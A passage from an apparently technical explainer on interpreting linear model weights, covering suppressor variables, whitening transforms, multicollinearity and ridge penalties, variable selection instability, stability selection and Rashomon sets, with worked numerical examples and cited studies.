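Wilming and colleagues then worked out how popular methods for explaining predictions treat this classifier. Several give the suppressor nonzero importance, including SHAP, which is based on Shapley values; LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one prediction; and permutation importance, which measures how much shuffling one input worsens a model's predictions. In the electrode example, shuffling x₂ raises the mean squared error from 0 to 2, and shuffling x₁ raises it to 4, so the electrode without any signal gets half the importance of the other. The methods that gave x₂ zero importance, including the activation pattern,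 all use the correlations in the data as well as the model.

Real suppressors are seldom perfectly uncorrelated with the outcome, as Wilming and colleagues acknowledge, and it is unclear what score a suppressor should get when there is some correlation. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) describes the size of the distortion in practice as hard to estimate and likely to differ between fields, and recommends simulating realistic data with known answers for each application.

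### Removing the correlation first

Since suppression depends on correlation between inputs, an analyst might try to remove the correlation before fitting the model. Whitening does this by replacing the inputs with weighted sums of them that are uncorrelated and have variance one. Many transforms meet this definition. In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) tested five methods. Three (sphering, symmetric orthogonalisation and optimal signal preservation) treat all inputs alike and keep each new input close to an original one. Cholesky whitening goes through the inputs in order and removes from each the part that the earlier ones predict. Partial regression replaces each input with the part that all the others fail to predict. It is not strictly whitening, because the results can still be correlated.

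Four of these transforms, applied to the two electrodes, give the following inputs and weights:

| Preparation | Replaces x₁ | Replaces x₂ | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | s + n | n | 1, −1 |
| Sphering | 0.89s + 0.45n | 0.89n − 0.45s | 0.89, −0.45 |
| Optimal signal preservation | 0.92s + 0.38n | 0.92n − 0.38s | 0.92, −0.38 |
| Cholesky, x₁ first | 0.71s + 0.71n | 0.71n − 0.71s | 0.71, −0.71 |
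| Partial regression | s | 0.5n − 0.5s | 1, 0 |

The prediction equals s in every row, so an analyst could not tell the models apart by their accuracy. Only partial regression brings the second weight to zero. Clark and colleagues found the same when they derived the best linear rule for the two classes of Wilming and colleagues.

But the model still depends on the second electrode after partial regression, because the new first input is x₁ − x₂. The subtraction previously visible in the weights now happens inside that input. The new second input has a weight of zero even though it contains some of the signal, which is the reverse of the original situation. Anyone who still labelled the two columns "first electrode" and "second electrode" would misread both weights.

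The order of the inputs matters for Cholesky whitening. With x₂ first, the new inputs are n and s, and the noise also gets a weight of zero. Clark and colleagues report a non-zero weight for that order, but their formula appears to leave the class difference on the first-listed input after the swap.

Other transforms worked better in their experiments. They used images of 8 by 8 pixels in which four-pixel shapes identified the class. A smoothed random background made neighbouring pixels correlated, so pixels outside the shapes could act as suppressors. They trained logistic regressions and two kinds of neural network on four tasks. They then applied 16 attribution methods, which score each pixel's importance, and measured how well the scores picked out the shapes. Averaged over tasks and methods, the three sphering-type transforms did best and came close to the results for uncorrelated backgrounds.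 Partial regression and Cholesky whitening did less well, though they sometimes did better than no transform. The gains varied considerably between attribution methods.

Clark and colleagues explain part of this gap by saying that the success of partial regression does not extend to more than two inputs. For the best linear rule, however, it does. If an analyst replaces every input with its remainder after regression on all the others, the least-squares weight on each remainder is the original input's covariance with the outcome divided by the remainder's variance. A pure suppressor has zero covariance with the outcome, so its weight is zero however many inputs there are.

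Three of the four tasks are not linear, so the result does not apply to them, and the images themselves probably explain more. Smoothing makes each pixel highly predictable from its neighbours, so the part they don't predict has a tiny variance. The pixel's weight is the covariance of that part with the outcome divided by this variance, so even a chance covariance can produce a large weight.

Another experiment from the same group suggests caution about attribution scores for images in general. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to tell cats from dogs, using training images in which a watermark was informative, uninformative or absent. Whether a test image had a watermark explained at least 45% of the variation in the importance assigned to the watermark's area, while the watermark's role in training explained at most 3%. The scores mostly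 reflected what stood out in the image. Whitening changes what stands out, so some of its benefit may have little to do with suppressors.

### Whether the weight is wrong

One can fairly defend the suppressor's weight, because the model does use x₂. If the second electrode were unplugged and always read zero, the predictions would become s + n, and R² would fall from 1 to 0. A technician who trusted the pattern entry of zero would conclude that the electrode was dispensable. On this view, a method that hides the suppressor misrepresents the model.

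The objection is right about the model, but people usually also read a large weight as evidence that the input is related to the outcome. Wilming and colleagues define importance to match this expectation, so that an input can be important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. The weight of −1 does not measure that association, so the input can have this weight without being important under their definition.

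The mistake matters in practice when someone acts on the weight. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that advice on how to change a model's prediction will often include changing a suppressor, which cannot change the real outcome. Advice to eat a larger breakfast before a diabetes test would be an example.

In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) extend activation patterns to non-linear models. They compute the patterns from the model's output instead of the true outcome, arguing that patterns computed from the true outcome would explain the task and not the model. In least squares without a penalty, each input has the same covariance with the output as with the true outcome, so the choice doesn't affect the relative size of the pattern's entries. The pattern can't distinguish two least-squares models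 that use the same inputs for different purposes, so the weights are still needed to see how each model makes its predictions.

A sizeable weight next to a correlation near zero suggests that an input may be a suppressor, but doesn't establish that it is one. In Simpson's example, treatment also had zero correlation with death and a small negative weight once sex was in the model. If sex was the only confounder, that weight was the real effect of the treatment, and the zero correlation was misleading. Carbohydrate and treatment both have zero correlation and a negative weight, so an analyst can decide which number to rely on only by knowing what causes what.

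## Why correlated inputs make weights unstable

A suppressor gets its weight through its correlation with another input. When inputs are very strongly correlated, a tiny change in the data can change the weights of suppressors and ordinary inputs greatly, and even reverse their signs, while the predictions hardly change. Statisticians call strong linear dependence among the inputs multicollinearity, or collinearity. It is common because analysts often measure nearly the same thing in several ways.

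### Two nearly identical inputs

Suppose two inputs have a correlation of r = 0.99 with each other, and correlations of R₁ = 0.60 and R₂ = 0.58 with the outcome. All three variables have mean zero and variance one, so the least-squares solution is ŵ = C⁻¹R. For two inputs this works out as

w₁ = (R₁ − rR₂) / (1 − r²) = (0.60 − 0.5742) / 0.0199 = 1.30

w₂ = (R₂ − rR₁) / (1 − r²) = (0.58 − 0.5940) / 0.0199 = −0.70

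The two inputs have almost the same positive correlation with the outcome, yet one gets a large positive weight and the other a large negative one. If the correlations R₁ and R₂ swap values, each changes by only 0.02, but the weights swap too, and each changes by 2.00.

The reason is easier to see if we split each weight into two terms:

w₁ = (R₁ + R₂) / 2(1 + r) + (R₁ − R₂) / 2(1 − r) = 0.30 + 1.00

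w₂ = (R₁ + R₂) / 2(1 + r) − (R₁ − R₂) / 2(1 − r) = 0.30 − 1.00

The 0.30 comes from what the inputs share, and it stays put when the correlations swap. The 1.00 comes from the difference between R₁ and R₂, which is only 0.02, divided by another number that is just as small. We can also write the whole model in terms of the average of the inputs and the difference between them:

prediction = 0.59 × average + 1.00 × (x₁ − x₂)

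The difference has a standard deviation of only 0.14, so the average determines most of the prediction in most cases. When both inputs equal 1, the original model and the swapped one both predict 0.59. But if x₁ is 1 and x₂ is −1, the original model predicts 2.00 and the swapped one predicts −2.00. Such a case would be extremely rare in these data, so a test on similar data would not reveal the disagreement.

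### The variance inflation factor

How much a weight varies from sample to sample depends on how well the other inputs predict its input. If R² measures this, then

variance of the weight = (error variance ÷ sample size) × 1/(1 − R²)

where the error variance is the part of the outcome's variance that the inputs leave unexplained. The last fraction is the variance inflation factor. The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem explains why it appears: only the part of an input that the others fail to predict determines its weight, and that part has a variance of 1 − R².

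In the example, R² is 0.99² and the factor is about 50. In a sample of 100, each weight therefore has a standard error of about 0.56, compared with 0.08 if the inputs were uncorrelated and the error variance were the same. Reducing the standard error to 0.08 with the correlated inputs would take about 50 times as much data. But the weight of 0.59 on the average already has a standard error of 0.08, because the sample is enough to estimate the sum of the two weights fairly precisely, though not how that sum divides between them.

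Textbooks usually derive the formula by assuming that the outcome is a weighted sum of the inputs plus unrelated noise. Sharma and colleagues drop that assumption and find that the total variance has a second part, which arises because the inputs also differ between samples, so the formula gives a lower bound on the total variance.

*Collinearity isn't a disease that needs curing* (Vanhove, 2021) illustrates this variation with 10,000 simulated samples of 50 observations each, in which two inputs were correlated at 0.98 and had true weights of 0.4 and 1.9. The estimates of the smaller weight correctly averaged 0.4, but they often had the wrong sign. If the inputs had a standard deviation of 1, the formula implies a standard error of about 2.5, so around 44% of the estimates would be negative.

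Vanhove does not regard this as a defect, because the confidence intervals widen along with the variation and still contain the true value at the stated rate. Morrissey and Ruxton (2018) make the same point in *Multiple Regression Is Not Multiple Regressions*, and object to the word "inflation" because it suggests that the standard errors are too large. In their simulations, with correlations between the inputs from −0.99 to 0.99, the average standard error closely matched the actual spread of the estimates. An input with no effect was significant at the 5% level in almost exactly 5% of samples.

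This defence works only for analysts who look at the confidence intervals. In one of Vanhove's datasets, the two inputs are jointly significant (p = 0.001), but the confidence interval for each weight includes zero. The analyst can be confident that at least one input matters but can't tell which. Someone who ranked the inputs by weight alone would still pick one as more important.

### Why predictions hold steady while weights swing

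Sharma and colleagues explain the behaviour of both weights and predictions with the eigenvectors of the correlation matrix C. Each eigenvector defines a weighted sum of the inputs, and its eigenvalue is the variance of that sum in the data. With two inputs, one eigenvector adds them and the other subtracts them:

u₁ = (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue 1 + r = 1.99

u₂ = (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue 1 − r = 0.01

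The inputs rise and fall together, so their sum varies a great deal and their difference barely at all. With any number of inputs, the least-squares weights are

ŵ = (u₁·R / λ₁) u₁ + (u₂·R / λ₂) u₂ + …

where λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the eigenvalues, and u₁·R measures how the first weighted sum varies with the outcome. Inverting C has turned each eigenvalue into its reciprocal. In the example, the fit multiplies the evidence about the sum by 0.5 and the evidence about the difference by 100. Any error in the evidence about the difference also grows a hundredfold.

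The same small eigenvalue that makes the weights unstable also limits the effect on the predictions. If the weights move a distance δ from the least-squares solution along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the mean squared error on the data rises by λδ². Raising w₁ by 0.5 and lowering w₂ by 0.5 increases the error from 0.630 to 0.635, while raising both by 0.5 increases it to 1.625. Sharma and colleagues call the directions with small eigenvalues "soft modes", by analogy with physical systems that fluctuate widely where movement takes little energy.

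This account also explains why the weights of similar inputs often alternate in sign. A weighted sum of nearly identical inputs can have a tiny variance only if the inputs cancel, which requires both positive and negative weights. When inputs form a sequence and their correlation decays with distance, the eigenvectors look like waves that get shorter as the eigenvalue falls, and least squares magnifies the shortest waves most.

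The predictions stay steady only for new data in which the inputs are correlated as before. *Prediction, Explanation, Multicollinearity, and Validity Concentration in Multiple Regression* (2015) reports that multicollinearity had no effect on the accuracy of least-squares predictions under the conditions it considered. But a model fitted to data in which two inputs rarely differ much gives little guidance on what happens when they do, as in the case with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1.

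### Superconductors and simulated glass

Sharma and colleagues tested their account on two physics datasets. The first covers 21,263 superconducting materials, and the outcome is the critical temperature, below which a material has no electrical resistance. One of the 81 inputs is the number of elements in the material. The other 80 are ten summaries, such as the mean, geometric mean and range, of each of eight properties of those elements, such as atomic mass. The second dataset covers 40,000 particles in a computer simulation of a glass-forming liquid, and the outcome is how far a particle moves on average over a set time. Its 60 inputs are six measures of the particle's surroundings, such as density and energy, each averaged over ten distances.

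The superconductor and glass datasets both contain many inputs that are nearly copies of each other. The smallest eigenvalue for the superconductors is about 0.00005, so inverting the matrix multiplies the evidence in that eigenvalue's direction by 20,000. The smallest eigenvalue for the glass is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is close to the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic.

The researchers fitted least squares to 500 bootstrap samples, which are random draws with replacement from the full dataset. With ten data points per input (810 materials or 600 particles), the standard deviation of many weights across the samples was at least as large as their average value. With 200 data points per input (16,200 materials or 12,000 particles), the standard deviations were much smaller. The models also predicted well, with an R² on held-out data of 0.735 for the superconductors and 0.739 for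 the glass. Both values were within 0.003 of those on the training data, so the models were not overfitting.

But similar inputs still had large weights of opposite sign. The mean and the geometric mean of a material's atomic masses are strongly correlated, and their correlations with critical temperature have the same sign, but their weights have opposite signs. In the glass data, the sign of the weight changed back and forth between averages of the same quantity over neighbouring distances. The weighted mean of the atomic radius had one of the largest weights in the superconductor model, even though the other inputs predict it almost perfectly (its variance inflation factor is about 10,000).

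The average weights barely differed between the small and large samples because all the bootstrap samples came from the same materials, and an average over 500 of them will be close to the weights for the full dataset at either sample size. A new collection of materials could still give different weights. By the formula, a weight with an inflation factor of 10,000 would have a standard error of about 0.35 even in a dataset of 21,263 materials, where the critical temperature has a standard deviation of 1.

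### What more data can cure

Small eigenvalues cause weights both to vary between samples and to take physically implausible signs, and researchers often treat these as one problem. Sharma and colleagues separate them because more data affects each one differently.

Weights vary less between samples as the sample grows, even when the inputs are correlated. But correlated inputs require more data, and an inflation factor of 50 means collecting 50 times as much to get the same precision as with uncorrelated inputs. Vanhove quotes two other remedies from York (2012). One is to find or create circumstances in which the inputs are less correlated. The other is to add inputs that explain more of the outcome, which reduces the error variance.

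More data can show whether an implausible sign is due to chance, but it won't remove a sign that results from the true correlations. If the true correlations in the two-input example are 0.60 and 0.58, the true least-squares weight on x₂ is −0.70. In a sample of 10,000, the estimated weight has a standard error of about 0.06, so the analyst can be almost certain that the true weight is negative. If both true correlations are 0.59, the estimated weights converge on 0.30 each as the sample grows, and a negative sign in a small sample would be due to chance.

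### What a ridge penalty does

Ridge regression, which Hoerl and Kennard proposed in 1970, adds the penalty α to every eigenvalue before inverting. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) motivates it by the large variances that least-squares weights can have. A penalty of 0.1 changes the multiplier for the sum in the two-input example from 0.50 to 0.48, but cuts the multiplier for the difference from 100 to 9. The weights become 0.28 + 0.09 = 0.37 and 0.28 − 0.09 = 0.19. (The units of the inputs affect how hard the penalty falls on each weight, which is why analysts usually standardise first.)

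| Penalty | Weight on x₁ | Weight on x₂ | R² | Variance inflation factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.30 | −0.70 | 0.370 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.365 | 13 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.353 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.311 | 0.1 |

The last column uses a generalised factor for ridge, which Sharma and colleagues write as a sum over eigenvectors. Each eigenvector contributes λ/(λ + α)², multiplied by the square of the input's entry in that eigenvector. The fraction is largest when λ equals α, where its value is 1/(4α), and the squared entries add up to one. Therefore

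variance inflation factor ≤ 1/(4α)

for every input in any standardised dataset. A common rule of thumb treats factors above 10 as severe, and a penalty of 0.025 is enough to rule them out. The bound also turned out to be a good approximation. In the superconductor and glass data, and in five others on subjects such as wine quality and online news, the largest factor stayed close to 1/(4α) over a wide range of penalties.

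Statisticians still debate how to define the variance inflation factor for ridge regression. *Anomalies in the Foundations of Ridge Regression* treats whether the factors must fall as the penalty grows as an open question. They must fall under the definition above, because every term in the sum falls.

With a penalty of 0.1 and only ten data points per input, the weights in both physics datasets varied much less between samples, the alternating signs largely disappeared, and the predictions remained good. However, the table suggests that the penalty had not uncovered the true weights. The weight on x₂ changes from negative to positive at a penalty of about 0.024, where R² has fallen by only 0.01, and nothing in the data distinguishes that penalty from those around it.

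Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability of linear regression models of glassy dynamics*, found the same on a larger scale. They described each particle of a simulated glass with 276 inputs, mostly counts of neighbours at various distances and angles, and refitted the model with penalties spanning many orders of magnitude. Accuracy barely changed until the penalty exceeded 0.1. Over much of that range, the weights changed so erratically that the researchers called their paths chaotic, and sampling error was too small to explain this. Earlier studies of glass had chosen the penalty that gave the most accurate predictions, but when accuracy varies this little, that means choosing almost arbitrarily among very different sets of weights.

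Stability does not determine a single penalty either, because the bound gives only the minimum needed to keep the variance down. The weights keep changing as the penalty grows past that minimum, so the analyst can narrow the choice to a range but has no principled way to pick one value within it. Sharma and colleagues used 0.1 in the earlier study but described the choice as tentative.

The plausible signs may also come from the penalty itself. When the penalty is very large, the ridge weights are approximately R/α, so they have the same signs and ratios as the inputs' separate correlations with the outcome. A moderate penalty gives a compromise between those correlations and the least-squares weights. In the flu example, a penalty above 3.2 would turn the vaccine's correct negative weight positive, even with old age in the model. Two inputs correlated at 0.6 would not need so large a penalty,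 but the example shows that ridge can replace a surprising sign with a familiar one even when the surprising sign is correct.

Vanhove repeated his simulation with ridge and found that the weights varied less but were biased. With strongly correlated inputs, the smaller weight was too large on average and the larger one too small, because ridge makes the weights of similar inputs more equal even when their true effects differ. The lasso does not reliably solve the problem either. In the 2025 glass study, it sometimes kept two inputs with a correlation of 0.99.

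Ridge is easier to justify when the aim is prediction. In the earlier study, Sharma and colleagues also described the glass with 120 inputs. The correlation between predicted and actual movement was only 0.35 without a penalty, but 0.87 with a penalty of 0.1. They attribute the poor result to severe overfitting, which would be surprising with about 20,000 training particles. Rounding error seems at least as likely, because the largest eigenvalue was more than 10¹⁷ times the smallest, a ratio too large for ordinary computer arithmetic to resolve. Whatever the cause, this result is an exception to the rule that multicollinearity doesn't harm predictions.

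### Should similar inputs have similar weights?

Sharma and colleagues' objection to opposite signs on similar inputs seems inconsistent with the definition of a weight. The weight of −0.70 on x₂ describes how predictions differ between cases with the same x₁. Among those cases, a higher x₂ means only that the two measurements disagree more. This disagreement need not be related to the outcome in the same way as what the measurements have in common.

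Morrissey and Ruxton give the example of predicting animals' reproductive success from body length and body mass. The weight on mass applies to animals of equal length, where extra mass means a fatter or more muscular animal. Length and mass could therefore reasonably have weights of opposite sign, even though longer animals are nearly always heavier. Morrissey and Ruxton say that when a weight changes sign as other inputs enter the model, the change is information about how the inputs are related.

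Strongly correlated inputs can need opposite weights, as in the electrode example from the previous section, where the second electrode records only noise. If the noise has 49 times the variance of the signal, the two recordings have a correlation of 0.99 and a variance inflation factor of 50, like the two inputs above. The correct weights are still 1 and −1, and the predictions are still perfect. An analyst who insisted on similar weights for similar inputs would reject this model, and a ridge penalty of 0.1 on the standardised inputs would reduce its R² from 1 to 0.18.

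The opposite signs in the physics data may also have a meaning. Subtracting the density averaged over one distance from the density averaged over a slightly longer one roughly measures how density changes away from the particle, and this change could affect how the particle moves. But it can't matter much for prediction, because in the earlier study a penalty of 0.1 on the same 60 inputs lowered the correlation between predicted and actual movement only from 0.86 to 0.85. A physicist looking for the main influences on movement would lose little by ignoring such contrasts.

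For the superconductors, the difference between the mean and the geometric mean of the atomic masses reflects how unequal the masses are. Masses of 10 and 10 give 10 for both, while masses of 2 and 18 give a mean of 10 and a geometric mean of 6. The standard deviation of the masses is also an input. In a material with two elements, the mean and the standard deviation determine both masses, so the geometric mean cannot change alone, just as age could not in the wage example. This makes it hard to read the opposite signs as an effect of combining light and heavy elements.

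Vanhove points out that this difficulty can arise no matter how weak the linear correlations are, for example when a model rates texts by their number of words, number of different words and the ratio between the two. Froman Walmsley and Morrissey (2022) make a related point about studies of brain size evolution in *Causation, not collinearity*. When brains and bodies evolve together, body size is partly a consequence of brain size, so a model with body size as an input can misstate the causes of brain size. They attribute this error to the mistaken causal structure, not the correlation.

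Vanhove is right, as are Morrissey and Ruxton, that multicollinearity does not make least-squares weights wrong. But Sharma and colleagues are also right that the weights in their models do not tell a physicist which properties matter, because each weight measures only how the prediction changes when one property changes and the others are held fixed. Much of the alarm about large weights also comes from overlooking that condition. A weight of −0.70 is the change in the prediction per unit of x₂, but with x₁ fixed, x₂ has a standard deviation of only 0.14, so a typical increase in x₂ alone lowers the prediction by about 0.10.

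An analyst with 100 observations of those two inputs can report that the outcome rises by 0.59, give or take 0.08, for each one-unit increase in their average. To learn what happens when the inputs differ, she needs more observations in which they differ.

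## Automatic variable selection and equally accurate models

An analyst with two nearly identical inputs will often drop one. With dozens of inputs, she will usually let an algorithm choose which to keep. When inputs are correlated, the ones the algorithm keeps may be only slightly more useful for prediction than the ones it drops, yet readers of the shorter model tend to assume that the remaining inputs are the ones that matter.

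### Three selection procedures

Best-subset selection compares every possible set of inputs of a given size and keeps the set with the smallest squared error. The amount of computation grows quickly. Choosing ten of the 81 inputs in the superconductor data means comparing about 1.9 trillion sets.

Stepwise selection avoids testing every subset of inputs by adding or removing one at a time. The forward version starts with no inputs and repeatedly adds the one that most reduces the error alongside those already chosen, until no addition improves the fit by more than some threshold. The backward version starts with all the inputs and repeatedly removes the least useful one. Both are fast, but neither reconsiders an earlier step.

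Suppose a pupil's final mark is the sum of a maths score and a reading score, which are uncorrelated and each have variance 1. A third input, a teacher's rating, has a correlation of 0.6 with each score but doesn't improve the prediction once both scores are included. Best-subset selection with two inputs chooses the two scores, which give an R² of 1. Forward selection starts with the teacher's rating, because its correlation with the mark is 0.85, compared with 0.71 for each score. It then adds one of the scores, which raises R² to only 0.78. A third step adds the other score, but the rating stays in the model.

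The lasso selects inputs and fits weights at the same time, but it does no better on the school example. It keeps only the rating when its penalty α is between 0.7 and 1.2 (on scikit-learn's scale, where the loss is half the mean squared error), and it keeps all three inputs at every smaller positive α. These results come from the exact correlations, so more data would not change them.

Whether the lasso can select the right inputs depends on the irrepresentable condition. This condition requires that when least squares is used to predict any irrelevant input from the relevant ones, the slopes add up to a total between −1 and 1, after reversing the sign of any slope whose input has a negative true weight. For the teacher's rating, the total is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, so the condition fails. If the correlations were 0.4, the total would be 0.8 and the lasso would leave the rating out. The relevant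 inputs must also have weights large enough to stand out from the noise, and the penalty must shrink as the sample grows, but not too fast. Analysts normally cannot check the condition because they would need to know which inputs are relevant.

### How near-duplicates trade places

In 1996, Leo Breiman called a model-selection procedure unstable if a small change in the data can greatly change the models it produces. By this definition, best-subset selection is unstable and ridge regression is stable.

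The two nearly identical inputs from the previous section show how this happens. Their correlations with the outcome are 0.60 and 0.58, so a procedure that keeps only one input will keep x₁. If the two correlations swap, it will keep x₂ instead. The lasso with α = 0.1 gives x₁ and x₂ weights of 0.50 and 0 before the swap and 0 and 0.50 after it. Ridge regression with a penalty of 0.1 keeps both inputs, and the swap only exchanges their weights of 0.37 and 0.19.

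Suppose the true correlations are 0.60 and 0.58 and the variables are normally distributed. In about 4% of samples of 100, x₂ will have the larger correlation with the outcome and will replace x₁. If the true correlations are 0.60 and 0.59, this happens in about 19% of samples. In a dataset with twenty independent pairs whose true correlations are 0.60 and 0.58, more than half of samples would have at least one pair in the wrong order.

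Breiman was mainly concerned with prediction, and he proposed perturbing the data many times, repeating the selection each time and averaging the resulting models. The average's predictions are more stable, but it includes every input that any of the models selected, so it may no longer be short. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) also points out that many different averages may fit the data equally well, so the analyst still has to choose which one to interpret.

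### Confidence intervals after selection

The usual formula for a confidence interval assumes that the analyst chose the inputs before seeing the data. If she has twenty uncorrelated inputs, none of them related to the outcome, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is about 64%. If an algorithm picks the strongest input and she tests only that one, the ordinary test doesn't account for its having been selected from twenty. Its estimated weight will also tend to be too large, because an input is more likely to be selected when chance has exaggerated its relationship with the outcome.

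Richard Berk and colleagues proposed a solution in 2013. Their confidence intervals estimate the weight an input would have if the analyst could fit her chosen model to the whole population, which need not be its weight in a true model. The intervals are wide enough to cover the corresponding weights in all possible submodels at once, with 95% probability. This guarantee holds however the analyst selected her inputs, even if she tried many models and kept the one she liked best.

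Confidence intervals that account for variable selection are wider. With twenty uncorrelated inputs and a known error variance, they extend 3.02 standard errors either side of the estimate instead of 1.96. The number of standard errors can be larger when inputs are correlated, and in the worst cases it grows roughly with the square root of the number of inputs.

A simpler method is to select the inputs on one half of the data and compute ordinary confidence intervals on the other half. Each stage then uses only half the data, and a different split may select different inputs. Jason Lee and colleagues (2016) developed intervals for the lasso that use all the data. Their method considers only the datasets in which the lasso would have made the same selection, and it assumes normally distributed errors and a penalty fixed in advance. The intervals can be extremely wide when an input was barely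 selected.

All of these methods give a valid interval for the weight in the selected model, but they do not show whether the analyst selected the right inputs. One analyst could report a valid interval around 0.60 for x₁, and another a valid interval around 0.58 for x₂. These results would not contradict each other, though a reader who saw only one model might think the other input didn't matter.

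### Stability selection

Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann proposed in 2010 that analysts should look at which inputs a procedure selects repeatedly. Their method, stability selection, works as follows:

1. Draw a random half of the data.
2. Run the lasso or another selection procedure on it, and record which inputs it keeps.
3. Repeat this many times, for example 100.
4. Keep the inputs that appear in at least a share π of the runs, where π is typically between 0.6 and 0.9.

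Under certain assumptions, the method also limits the number of mistakes. If there are p inputs and the procedure selects q of them on average in each run, then

expected number of irrelevant inputs kept ≤ q² / ((2π − 1)p)

With 1,000 inputs, 20 selected per run and a threshold of 0.9, the bound is 400/800 = 0.5. The bound assumes that the procedure does at least as well as random guessing and is equally likely to select any irrelevant input. The second assumption fails when one irrelevant input is a close proxy for the relevant ones and the others are not.

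An input can be selected repeatedly because the procedure keeps making the same mistake. In the school example, the lasso would select the teacher's rating in nearly every half of a large dataset, so the rating would easily pass. Meinshausen and Bühlmann proposed a variant of the lasso that penalises each input by a randomly varying amount, which makes such mistakes less likely.

Near-duplicates cause the opposite problem. Suppose a procedure keeps exactly one of two near-duplicate inputs in every run, and keeps each about half the time. A threshold of 60% then removes both, even though every run kept one of them. A weaker input with no duplicate could appear in 70% of the runs and be kept. The analyst can avoid this by grouping similar inputs first and counting how often the procedure selects any member of a group, although this doesn't show which member matters.

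### A study in which linear models looked stable

One experiment seems to contradict the claim that linear models are fragile. In *Assessing the Stability of Interpretable Models*, Guidotti and Ruggieri (2018) compared linear models (least squares, ridge and the lasso) with decision trees and sets of if-then rules on ten public datasets with 208 to 581,012 rows. They left the data unchanged, applied one of three feature selection methods, or applied one of three instance selection methods, which balance the classes by removing, copying or synthesising rows. For each condition, they fitted 50 models to different parts of the data and measured how much each pair of models overlapped in the inputs they used.

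The linear models agreed most, and on a large census dataset their agreement was close to perfect under every kind of preparation. Decision trees were among the least stable models. The accuracy ranking was roughly the reverse, with trees and rules at the top and linear models at the bottom. Guidotti and Ruggieri concluded that there is a trade-off between stability and accuracy.

Much of this stability follows from the design. Least squares and ridge give almost every input a nonzero weight, so two such models fitted to the same columns will use the same variables even if their weights differ. Any two of the 50 training sets also shared about 90% of their rows, which is a milder test than collecting new data.

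The lasso can drop inputs, but the researchers left its penalty at scikit-learn's default of 1.0 and coded the classes as integers. If two classes are coded 0 and 1, this penalty gives zero weight to every input with a standard deviation of 2 or less, including every yes-or-no column, however well the input predicts the class. The lasso may therefore have chosen the same inputs each time largely because their units gave them large values. The integer coding probably also made the linear models less accurate, because a regression treats the codes as points on a scale, and one dataset has 19 classes.

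To measure the weights separately, the study ranked the inputs by the absolute size of their weights and compared the rankings across the 50 fits. The lasso's rankings were generally more stable than ridge's, which Guidotti and Ruggieri attribute to the lasso using fewer inputs. Feature selection made the rankings more variable for ridge but not for the lasso, while instance selection did the reverse. The experiment is reasonable evidence that trees change their inputs more readily than linear models. But Lipton's remark was about weights, and ridge can use the same inputs every time while changing their order of importance.

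### The Rashomon set

Resampling shows how the selected model changes when the data change. Even on a fixed dataset, many models may be almost as accurate as the best one. Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a Japanese film that gives four different accounts of the same murder. The Rashomon set consists of all models of a given kind whose error is within a small margin of the lowest error.

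For the two near-duplicate inputs, least squares gives weights of 1.30 and −0.70 and a squared error of 0.630. Among models whose error is at most 10% higher (an R² of at least 0.307, compared with 0.370 for least squares), the weight on x₁ ranges from −0.48 to 3.08 and the weight on x₂ from −2.48 to 1.08. The sum of the two weights stays between 0.34 and 0.84, so all of these models predict a higher outcome when both inputs rise together. However, each input's weight is positive in some of the models and negative in others.

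The margin must be chosen carefully when outcomes are noisy. The flu model with vaccination as its only input explains about 0.05% of the variance in flu, so a margin of just 1% would count models as "equally good" even if they predict worse than one that gives everybody the same risk.

Models of different kinds can also be about equally accurate while relying on different inputs. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, used permutation importance to compare how much several models relied on each input in FICO data about loan applicants. Logistic regression had an accuracy of 73.1%, and its loss rose by 23% when they shuffled a measure of how much of each applicant's revolving credit was in use. Another interpretable model, which adds up several small risk scores, had an accuracy of 73.8% and did not rely on that input at all. Boosted trees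 (72.3%) relied most on an external risk score, which the other two models relied on little.

An analyst can report an input's importance across a Rashomon set as a range instead of a single number. If the input is important even in the model that relies on it least, every good model of that kind needs it. If the range includes zero, at least one good model does not rely on it.

Until recently, finding the whole Rashomon set was impractical for linear models that choose a few inputs from many. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (Liu and Lodi, 2026) does this for generalised linear models, a family that includes least squares and logistic regression. Its program splits the possible combinations of inputs into branches by including or excluding one input at a time, and computes a lower bound on the loss for each branch. To find the single best model, it discards a branch when this bound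 is no lower than the lowest loss found so far. To collect the Rashomon set, it discards a branch only when the bound exceeds the lowest loss by more than the margin.

The program processes many branches at once on a graphics processor. In the hardest simulated problem, which allowed a logistic regression at most ten of 500 inputs, the program took about 72 minutes to find the best model and prove it was the best. There are roughly 2.5 × 10²⁰ possible sets of ten inputs, but the program examined only 3.8 million branches. If the Rashomon set is too large to list, the program can return a fixed number of the best models.

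Liu and Lodi tested the method on simulated data with 1,000 inputs, ten of which affected the outcome. Neighbouring inputs had a correlation of 0.9. They collected the 1,000 best models, each with a different set of inputs, and counted how often each input appeared. They also measured how much a model's loss rose when they removed each input's contribution and kept the other weights fixed. Both measures mostly picked out the true inputs. The main exception was input 599, which took the place of its neighbour, the true input 600. The two had similar importance scores, so someone looking at the whole collection could see that they were almost interchangeable.

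These scores still need careful reading because near-duplicate inputs split the count between them, as they do in stability selection. The other weights also stay fixed, so the rise in loss measures how much a particular model uses an input, not how well a refitted model could perform without it. Rudin and colleagues recommend the Rashomon Importance Distribution, which finds the good models for each of many resampled datasets and combines their importance scores. It accounts for both chance variation in the data and disagreement between good models.

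### When an important input is missing

A Rashomon set contains only models built from measured inputs, so an input can be essential to all of them only because it stands in for an unmeasured variable. Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2026), in *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, extend the method to this case. They imagine dividing people into groups by the value of the unmeasured variable and finding the best model of the measured inputs within each group. If the analyst can state a maximum error for these group models when applied to everybody, a Rashomon set with that error limit contains all of them. The range of an input's importance across this enlarged set then covers its importance in every group.

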